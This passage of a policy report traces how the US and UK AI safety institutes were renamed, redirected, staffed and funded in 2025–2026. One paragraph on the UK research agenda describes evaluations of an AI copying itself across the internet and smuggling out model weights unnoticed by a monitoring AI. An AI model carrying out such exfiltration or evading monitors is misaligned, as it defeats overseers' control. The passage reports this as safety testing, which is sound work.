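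New instructions came in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would now focus more on the potential of commercial AI, while still testing systems for safety and vulnerabilities. Compared with the founding tasks, the list that NIST now gives looks like this:

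| Founding tasks, 2023 | Present tasks |
|---|---|
| standards for the safety, security and testing of models | guidance on measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| ways of authenticating AI-made content | not on the list |
| test environments for emerging risks and known harms | unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons |
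| – | compare American systems with rivals' and report on international competition |
| – | look for back doors and foreign influence in rivals' systems |
| – | develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies |
| – | "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensure American "dominance" of international standards |

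The present tasks do not include the word "safety". The change from "emerging" to "demonstrable" risks may matter more, because it weakens the institute's case for studying dangers that nobody has yet observed. In 2025 most worries about AI systems escaping human control concerned such dangers, though this is less true now that incidents have begun to make the news.

The last task, unlike the others, creates a conflict of interest. An institute that has to persuade foreign governments that American AI needs little regulation has a reason to keep quiet about its flaws. No public evidence shows that this conflict has changed a test result, but the institute did not have it in 2023.

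In remarks quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But in the same statement he committed the institute to finding threats and vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the day after the announcement, called the language "somewhat contradictory", because the institute was supposed to uphold national-security standards without letting them limit innovators.

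Others saw more continuity. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Later events partly support this view, since testing continued, although the government wanted different things from the results. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by June 2026 the institute had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered pre-deployment testing. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

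### The halt on publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gave a central part of frontier testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, were to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

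The order does not name the institute. The Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of several bodies that the three agencies must consult. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the institute kept its work on biological and chemical dangers. But cyber attacks came first on the institute's list of demonstrable risks, and it was now at best an adviser on the government's main test for them.

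A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the institute because of growing national-security concerns. The institute was reportedly told to stop publishing the findings of its tests on frontier models.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator from the president's own Republican Party, objected in a letter of 26 June. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and that the institute had earned the trust of the leading American developers. He especially valued its public evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had exposed security weaknesses and so helped American businesses avoid them. He did not oppose the NSA's new role, but asked the White House to let the two bodies work together and, "to the extent possible", to let the institute publish. His argument was much more about competing with China than about safety.

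The halt was partial. The institute's page carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the newspaper's report. In December 2026 NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on the institute's draft guidance for uplift studies, and had published its advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. Yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why.

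These accounts are consistent if the instruction covers test results for American models but not research on methods or assessments of Chinese models. The White House has not confirmed this, and it did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute. In late 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly published results from their pre-deployment tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both evaluations that Budd cited in 2026 were of Chinese models. The US institute's public work may therefore have shifted towards foreign systems, in line with its new tasks, well before anyone told it to stop publishing.

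There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals choose their tools, and under the order the agencies can still share results with developers. The UK institute also leaves its plans for biology and chemistry out of its research agenda, saying the work is too sensitive to describe in full. But when an institute publishes no results for the most capable models, outsiders can't tell whether it is still testing them properly or whether anyone acts on what it finds.

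### A new name and closer ties to the White House

At the end of September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026) reports that he thought AI's only problem was its branding. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials knew they were expected to use the new term. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" while flights were grounded nationwide.

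This renaming did not change the institute's tasks. In slides from June 2025, NIST (2025) described the institute as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and research on commercial AI systems. The current mandate opens with the same sentence, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

The change in who gives the institute its orders is more important. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, dates it to about April, when Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination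 with the Commerce Department. Two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

Budd seems to have known who was making the decisions. He addressed his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent only a copy to Lutnick, who formally oversaw the institute.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Defenders replied that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence while losing independence. A separate problem is that the change was informal, and as quiet as Strategic Computing's change of direction. The institute is still part of NIST on paper, so if it withholds a report, Congress may struggle to find out who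 made the decision.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the UK institute's name and tasks until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change and that the new name reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. He presented the change as part of the government's plan for economic growth. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

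That last claim was nearly true. The founding document of 2023 named four areas for testing, and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, covers almost all of the same ground:

| Founding document, 2023 | Research agenda after the renaming |
|---|---|
| capabilities that help people to do harm, such as cyber crime or making weapons | split into cyber misuse, "dual-use science" and criminal misuse |
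| effects on society, including manipulation, privacy, bias and discrimination | "human influence" and "societal resilience"; no work on bias |
| how well safeguards work | kept |
| loss of human control | kept, as "autonomous systems" |

Research on loss of control is the best test of whether the new name narrowed the institute's work, because it has the least to do with security in the ordinary sense of stopping criminals and hostile states. The agenda describes fifty tasks for measuring whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. One requires the system to smuggle out a model's weights while doing legitimate work, without alerting another AI that is watching. The institute also lists "alignment" and "control" among its subjects, meaning making AI systems behave as intended and keeping them in check if they don't.

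Its methods also stayed much the same. The agenda includes automated tests, expert probing and uplift studies, all of which Ilott and Leung had described a few months before the renaming. The institute had more than eighty automated tests for cyber misuse alone.

The main thing the institute lost was its work on bias. One defence of that decision is that other British regulators already deal with discrimination, and an institute of about a hundred researchers would do worse work if it tried to cover every harm AI might cause. The Lisbon Strategy shows the danger of refusing to drop any goals. The objection is that the decision seems to have come from the government rather than from a new assessment of the risks. The institute says in its agenda that its programme has changed with AI's capabilities and risks, "as well as government and international priorities", and nothing Kyle said suggested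 that bias had become less of a risk.

Rost (2026) takes this objection further in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria from political theory. Rost rates the UK institute "strained" on resilience, the ability to weaken gradually under stress instead of collapsing. No law created the institute, ministers renamed it within fifteen months and changed its scope for political reasons, and nothing would replace it if it lost their support. Rost counts Inspect, the institute's free testing software, as a partial safeguard because it would survive the institute, but adds that tools do little without a body that can act on the findings.

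The ratings are one person's judgment, as Rost acknowledges. They also give less support than they seem to for legislation alone as a remedy. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, is backed by decades of legislation but gets the same resilience rating as the UK institute, partly because it has lost about 15 per cent of its workforce. An act of Parliament would have addressed one of Rost's complaints about the UK institute, but it might not have changed the rating.

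Rost gives the UK institute a higher accountability rating, adequate, largely because it publishes its evaluations and tools. By the same standard, the US institute has probably become less accountable since June 2026.

Other bodies dropped the word "safety" around the same time. The international network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Rost says the network "has frayed" because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. But NIST lists a joint exercise by the UK and US institutes under the names they adopted in 2025, so the two still seem to be working together.

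### The Alan Turing Institute

Formal independence might not have protected the UK institute from any of this. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity with its own trustees, but it was relying on a five-year government grant of £100 million. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, asking that the Turing put defence and national security first. He suggested that it needed different leaders to do this and warned that the government could review its long-term funding. Gurr promised more work on defence, and in September the chief executive announced her departure.

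Kyle's letter was only one of the causes. The Turing was already cutting jobs and projects, and in late 2024 more than ninety of its staff had told the trustees that they had lost confidence in its leadership. A stronger institute might have argued back, and as a charity it would have been free to refuse the minister's request, but it would still have depended on a grant that the minister could withdraw.

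The Turing's independence did slow Kyle down a little. He had to write to its chair and wait for the trustees to respond, whereas he could change the AI Security Institute's scope by announcing it, because that institute was part of his own department.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Official sources have since disagreed about where the institute belongs. Its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on a web page that still described the institute as part of DSIT on 30 November.

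The website is out of date, and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and co-ordinates the rest of the government. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), an official fact sheet of 22 July, gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. On 23 September the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), used Cabinet Office letterhead to write to a parliamentary committee. The Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for the institute the same day (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Narayan's job is split between the Cabinet Office and the business department (Government Technology, *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*), which may account for some of the confusion.

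The institute fared better than some other parts of the old department. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that ministers had still not decided where those parts would go.

The government made the move because it considered AI had become urgent enough to run from the centre. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop calls the whole reorganisation a mistake. DSIT had existed for only three years and had just got over the disruption of being set up. Its work is now split between three departments with wider concerns. The minister for AI has duties in two of them, neither of which runs the government's digital service. Dunlop adds that reorganisations on this scale can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, much of it in lost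 productivity.

These are strong arguments about technology policy in general, but they apply less clearly to the institute, which moved intact and gained direct access to a prime minister who turned out to want its advice. On 29 November its directors warned Burnham that, unless something changed, AI could outpace people's ability to supervise it, though they were highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

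Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and had the institute publish it. In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he credits Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute and calls it "a global asset". He then gave it more tasks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami. It will also open its expertise to other countries and offer AI companies independent evaluations of their models.

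These tasks are about safety in the original 2023 sense, whatever the institute is called. They also complicate Rost's account, in which scope shifts with politics, because this time the institute's own findings helped persuade the politicians.

In 2026 both governments moved their institutes closer to the head of government, with opposite effects on what the public could read. Britain announced the move in a fact sheet and published its institute's warning letter. In the United States, anonymous officials disclosed the arrangement, and the institute's reports on frontier models stopped appearing. Being close to power does not in itself silence an institute, but Burnham chose to publish the letter, and a prime minister who found such a warning inconvenient could choose not to.

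### The present texts and the four questions

Few of the institutes' present goals have a measure, a date, an owner and a consequence:

| Goal | Measure | Date | Owner | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute's six tasks | none | none | the institute, though White House officials help to run it | none |
| US order of June 2026: classified test of cyber capabilities | a threshold, set by the NSA's director | 1 August 2026 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | none |
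| UK institute's research agenda | none | none | the institute | none |
| UK institute's work on international standards | whether it publishes them | before the Miami G20 meeting | the institute | none, beyond embarrassment for the prime minister |
| Burnham's planned "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | whether the G20 agrees to it | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | the prime minister, who cannot compel other countries | none |

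The two governments set deadlines for products they wanted quickly, but not for the institutes' continuing work. Even the goals with deadlines have weak measures of success. The institute can publish standards that no company follows, and because the American test is classified, outsiders can't judge whether the three agencies have built it well. The agencies also share responsibility for the test, and shared responsibility was one of the Lisbon Strategy's weaknesses.

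Tasks with no measure or date are easy for a new minister to replace. In 2025 nobody could show whether the US institute had met or missed its founding tasks, so Lutnick could drop one of them, authenticating AI-made content, from the new list without having to say whether the work was finished. Still, it would be unfair to demand a single number from a research body, since ICOT had one and pursuing it kept the project on a course that led to few users.

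## Recruiting and keeping the institutes' staff and leaders

The UK institute has hired more than a hundred technical specialists for much less than AI companies pay, though it hired some of the best-paid for only two years. The US institute has lost three directors since February 2025, and by the end of September 2026 none of its teams was hiring. Neither institute publishes how many people leave each year, so outsiders can't tell how much experience either is losing.

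### Why the work needs specialists

Almost anyone with some programming skill can run a ready-made test on an AI model, but interpreting the score takes experience. IFP, a think tank that has estimated what the US institute's work would cost, explains that a model's performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes or try again. A tester who builds weak scaffolding may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Testers also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or just tried every possible answer, and whether a faulty question caused a failure.

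People who test for biological and chemical dangers need to know the science as well. In *Chief Research Officer*, a 2026 advertisement for someone to lead its research, the UK institute asked for "a significant body of research work in frontier AI". Few people have that, and AI companies want the same people to build and test their own models.

### Pay at the institutes and the companies

A 2025 advert from the UK institute, listed in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered £145,000 a year at the top technical level. The civil-service salary was £68,770, and a "technical talent allowance" made up the rest. Anthropic has advertised a research post at £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares in the company. Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a listing for Anthropic's London office, gives a range of £260,000 to £370,000, the bottom of which is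 1.8 times the institute's top figure.

Some other AI jobs in the British government pay more than the institute's research posts. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*).

The US government limits its officials' pay. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, puts the highest ordinary federal salary at $195,200 and the limit with bonuses at $250,600. The median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. Recruits from AI companies generally have to sell most of their shares in technology firms. Agencies can exceed the pay limits for a few posts, and IFP expects the US institute to need special pay scales for its senior researchers.

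Low pay does not make recruitment impossible. Mahmood notes that many top researchers choose an employer partly for its mission. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme offering one- or two-year technical jobs, drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because expressing interest takes little effort and most of these people were probably not specialists in frontier models.

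Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, told a House committee in July 2026 that testers were especially hard to recruit. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted talented people to come "for tours of duty". Short terms should make recruitment easier, since more people can afford a pay cut for two years than for twenty. But the institute would then be training people who intend to leave, as Alvey and ICOT did with their borrowed staff.

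### How the UK institute hires

British civil-service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition. This is much slower than the hiring AI specialists are used to, where they start a job about a week after applying. In 2024 the UK institute raised the problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service recruitment. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), published by the Commission, describes the solution.

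The law lets the commission exempt a job from competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The commission tried out "class approvals" with the institute. These set conditions in advance for a type of job and for how the institute fills it, so the institute can hire a person who meets them without asking permission each time. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute must report whom it appoints. The commission was satisfied with the trial, so it raised the number of exemptions and offered the approach to other organisations.

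However, the exemptions last only for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen appointments at the institute, which the ministry reported between April and October 2025. All are temporary and approved for 24 months, which is shorter than the usual loan to ICOT. They include the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. Unless the institute renews these appointments or makes them permanent, they will all end around 2027. The list covers only senior pay levels, so it does not show how many other staff are on similar terms.

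The UK's AI Security Institute can also recruit from many more countries than its American counterpart. For technical jobs, it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, although security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level at least ten. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the US institute employs only American citizens, who must work in person in Washington or San Francisco. It therefore has to turn away foreign researchers whom AI companies in San Francisco can hire.

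The British approach has worked well so far, at least in increasing staff numbers. In June 2023 the ministry employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In a 2026 advert, *Director AISI*, it reported more than 100 technical staff and about 200 staff in all, including policy, operations and national security. The often-quoted total of about a hundred therefore covers only around half of the organisation.

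NIST publishes no such figures for the US institute, but its budget gives a rough upper limit. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The institute had about $15 million in 2026, counting part of a loan. That would pay for about 43 technical employees if the institute spent nothing on computers. It may have more staff if other bodies lend it employees. When NIST updated the institute's careers page on 30 September 2026, it marked all six teams "not hiring at this time", without giving a reason.

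### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the US institute seemed about to lose most of its staff at once. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2025) that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that the institute was "gutted". The plan targeted employees on probation, who are mostly recent hires, and the institute had few other employees because it was barely a year old. The institute had also just lost its director, and the government had left its staff out of an AI summit in Paris.

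Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for". Frazier (2025) argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the layoffs would probably delay Trump's own goals for AI.

The actual cuts, on 3 March, were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported 73 dismissals, 42 of them in the offices that handle the CHIPS Act, a law to support American chip-making. None of the 73 were technical staff, so the institute's testers seem to have kept their jobs. The threat may still have persuaded some testers to leave and discouraged other people from applying, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

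### Who has led the institutes

| Institute | Leader | In post | Background and departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | first director; left soon after the change of president |
| US | unclear | February 2025 to April 2026 | – |
| US | Collin Burns | four days in April 2026 | former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic; the administration removed him |
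| US | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | former head of science at the energy department; resigned |
| US | Arvind Raman (acting) | from July 2026 | also the director of NIST |
| UK | Oliver Ilott | 2023 to about September 2025 | founding director; promoted within the parent ministry |
| UK | Adam Beaumont (interim) | about September 2025 to August 2026 | came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned there |
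| UK | Henry de Zoete | from August 2026 | former adviser to the prime minister, who led the work of setting up the institute |

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly left on 5 February 2025, after securing the US institute's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear who, if anyone, held her post permanently over the next fourteen months. In March 2026 the chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced the institute's work (NIST, 2026). NIST, the institute's parent agency, was also short of permanent leaders. Axios (2025) reported that an acting director was running NIST in February 2025, and slides from NIST (2025) show acting heads of finance, legal affairs and standards coordination that June.

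Accounts of Burns's removal differ. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon about military uses of its models. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that he was forced out once the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department says it chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Those formalities could easily have taken up his first four days, so the accounts may describe the same events, but the department gave no reason for changing its mind.

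The department introduced Fall in April as "the next Director", without indicating that his term would be short. After he resigned in July, an official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Either the department was playing down an unplanned exit, or it knew in April that the institute would soon need yet another director.

Raman had been running NIST for three weeks when he took over the institute as well. He is an engineer whose research covers microscopy, biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but ANSI (2026), an American standards body, reported in September that Raman was still leading both organisations. A head with a second full-time job has less time to recruit specialists or to defend the institute when another agency wants to take over its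 work.

The UK institute has also had three leaders in under three years, but the changes were less disruptive because most of the people involved already knew the institute. Ilott moved up to run AI policy in the parent ministry, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported, so Beaumont could still consult him. De Zoete became director five months after returning to government as a part-time AI adviser in March 2026, an appointment reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026).

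Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, was promoted from within the institute, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* presented him as a second outside hire. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute and had since led its research and evaluation teams.

The technical leadership looks less settled. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024, had split her time between the institute and the prime minister's office since August 2025. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office announced the change along with her part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The institute's 2026 adverts describe the chief research officer as the director's equal and co-leader, but UKTN's report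 on the August appointments does not mention anyone in that post.

### What a team keeps after three years

Suppose a team starts with 100 people and loses a quarter of its members each year. After one year 75 of the original members remain, after two years about 56, and after three years about 42. If the team replaces everyone who leaves, its headcount stays at 100 even though more than half of the original members have gone by the end of the third year.

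| Share of people leaving each year | Originals after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| 25% | 75 | 56 | 42 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 | 22 |
| two-year contracts, none renewed | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that long-serving staff are as likely to leave as newcomers. If most leavers are newcomers, more of the original staff stay. The last row assumes that everyone starts together and nobody leaves early. Fixed terms help with planning because they make departures predictable, but unless the institute renews many of them, it keeps less experience than it would even if it lost 40 per cent of its staff each year.

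The 25 per cent figure is only an illustration, because the real rates are unknown. The Civil Service Commission's list records some of the people who joined the UK institute but none who left. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists the seven leaders whom the Commerce Department named in 2024, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. NIST does not publish a headcount or say how many of the seven still work at the US institute.

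Rapid growth also hides turnover. The UK institute went from just over 30 technical staff to just over 100 in about two years, so roughly 70 per cent of its technical staff would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left. To judge how well the institutes keep people, outsiders would need to know what share of each year's starting technical staff were still there at the end of the year, and where the others went.

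### What Inspect can preserve

When people leave, the knowledge they have already turned into software is the easiest to keep. The UK institute, for example, released its testing tool, Inspect, in May 2024. To build a test, a researcher supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that specifies how the model should attempt them and with which tools, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Inspect then runs the test and logs what the model did.

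A researcher who leaves an institute may have written a test of whether a model can break into a practice computer network. A successor can run the same test on next year's model and compare the results. People outside the UK institute also use Inspect, its open-source testing software, so a new recruit may already know it from a university or a company. If the institute closed, those users would have a reason to keep the software working, whereas the software from ICOT, which ran Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, had few outside users.

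Inspect is less useful for passing on staff members' judgment. The code does not record why its author rejected an easier task, which strange results turned out to be mistakes, or whom to call at a company when its model behaves oddly. Outsiders also cannot maintain the tests that the institute keeps secret.

Tests also go out of date, so someone has to keep writing harder ones, and that takes the same scarce people as building the first set. The UK institute has already found models doing better than experts on tests in biology, chemistry and cyber security, and a test that every new model passes can't show which of them is more dangerous. IFP expects a good set to last for many years before it needs major updates, which would let an institute move its engineers to other work, but this looks optimistic.

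Written records can fill some of these gaps if they give the reasons for decisions as well as the results. But Alvey's ten-year plan for AI was written down and the programme's successors still lost sight of it, so institutes also need someone who can tell newcomers which records matter.

Overlapping appointments are the best way to pass on experience, because a newcomer can watch an experienced colleague make decisions and ask about them. A three-month overlap on a two-year post adds only an eighth to the salary cost. The approvals for the fifteen British appointments of 2025 expire within about six months of each other, so the institute should decide early which people to keep and bring in replacements for the others before they leave. Its leadership already has some overlap, since Burnikell worked under both previous directors and Leung is still available as vice-chair. Burns, by contrast,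 had only four days to learn anything that could be passed on to a successor.

### Moving between institutes and companies

Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before she joined the UK institute (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Burns had worked at two of the companies whose models the US institute tests. People with this background know how a company prepares a model for release and which safety checks are practical in the time available. That helps fill the gaps in what companies tell the UK institute. Testers who leave to join a company can help too, if they bring the institute's methods with them and take its warnings seriously.

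The same movement creates conflicts of interest. A tester who owns shares in a company gains if its model gets a good report, and one who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient. A tester who leaves for a rival may know things about the company's unreleased models that would help the rival.

A dispute of this kind arose in September 2026 over Matt Clifford, who had been the prime minister's AI adviser before Leung. He took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds cutting-edge research, much of it related to AI. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a "clear conflict of interest". She asked the minister for AI what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious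 to manage by standing aside from particular decisions. Clifford did not work for the UK institute, but its staff, who see companies' models before release, could face the same questions.

Both governments have rules to limit conflicts of interest, and these rules have drawbacks. The American requirement to sell shares removes a financial interest but makes a large pay cut even larger. In Britain, senior civil servants and special advisers must apply for approval before taking certain outside jobs. In August 2026 the Civil Service Commission began publishing monthly figures on how long these applications take to process. It is unclear how far the rules apply to the British institute's temporary researchers, most of whom are probably not senior civil servants in the usual sense.

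Burns's removal was a much blunter response. His past work did create a difficulty, since he would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models and those of its competitors. He could have stood aside from the Anthropic tests, but a director who can't deal with one of the leading developers can do only part of the job. Even so, if the Post's account is right, officials removed him because of where he had worked, without trying any of the usual safeguards. That gives other company researchers, whom Kratsios hoped would come for tours of duty, a reason to stay away.

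Exchanges between institutes avoid most of these conflicts. Britain and Canada agreed in 2024 to create ways to lend each other staff, and Transformer reported that Britain and the United States had committed in 2025 to "exchanging talent". A tester on loan from another government has experience of evaluating models and no commercial employer to favour. But they may know no more than their hosts about how companies build models. Under the American citizenship rule, a British researcher could also join the US institute only as a visitor.

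## Money, legal basis and access to AI models

An AI safety institute depends on its funding, its legal position and its access to unreleased models, and it can lose one of these while keeping the others. In September 2026 the UK institute lost early access to new models from American companies, a month before the government promised it another £120 million. The US institute has testing agreements with five developers but only about $10 million a year to carry them out. Neither institute has a basis in legislation, which a minister or president could not undo alone. Legislation would probably help the US institute more, because most of the companies whose models the UK institute tests are outside British jurisdiction.

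### Two very different budgets

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US institute for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The $10 million is a ceiling, so the Commerce Department could spend less.

The British figure is harder to convert to a yearly one. The New York Times put the UK institute's funding at £360 million by 2026. If that covers only the first three years, it is £120 million a year (about $160 million), or sixteen times the American figure. If it has to last until the end of the decade, it is about £56 million a year ($75 million), still more than seven times the American figure. These calculations are this report's own.

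The government announced the extra £120 million on 23 October 2026, five days before its Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes it as part of a package against cyber attacks, biological threats and new dangers from AI, but does not give the period the money covers. Even spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, about four times the US institute's budget. The package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

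Five weeks later the Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had put £500 million towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The £120 million is presumably part of that. Ministers could move money from testing models to protecting hospital computers without changing the total, so tracking the institute's funding requires a separate figure.

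### Yearly votes and longer settlements

Congress normally funds each agency one year at a time. It often misses the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, and agencies then usually continue at the previous year's funding level and cannot begin new projects. In Britain, the Treasury uses spending reviews to set each department's budget for several years. Parliament still votes on the money annually, but a government with a majority wins that vote, so departments can plan further ahead. For example, they can sign a three-year contract for computers with less risk than an American agency that knows only this year's budget.

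The British institute's funding is less secure than it sounds, because the settlement goes to its parent department and not to the institute. The department that used to pay for it no longer exists, and the institute now depends on the Cabinet Office's priorities for its funding.

The programmes of the 1980s suggest that annual funding is not the main danger. Japan's industry ministry had to win ICOT's budget from the finance ministry every year, yet the budget rose for most of a decade. Alvey had five years of funding and ran into trouble when its leaders could not find out what would follow. A long settlement removes the yearly risk of a cut but leaves a larger risk when it expires, which for the UK institute is at the end of the decade. The US institute's more immediate problem is its small budget, which would pay for a few dozen technical staff at most.

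### What a president or minister can change alone

Since 2025 the US and British governments have changed their institutes' names, tasks and leaders without asking their legislatures. A US commerce secretary could also close the American institute and either give its work to another office in NIST, its parent agency, or end the work altogether. The secretary couldn't abolish NIST itself, because it was established by an act of Congress. In Britain the prime minister can move the institute between departments, as Andy Burnham did in July 2026, and could just as easily merge it into another body.

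A bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish the US institute in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less.

Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the institute needed. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, $20 million would pay for about 57 of them and $100 million for about 285, with nothing left for computers. He also proposed removing a limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the institute could hire, but withdrew that too. The committee's chairman, Brian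 Babin, supported more money but did not want to risk the bill's progress. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

By December members of Congress had moved on to broader proposals. Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none is law:

| Proposal | Main provisions |
|---|---|
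| Obernolte's bill, June 2026 | puts the existing institute into law; authorises $20m a year |
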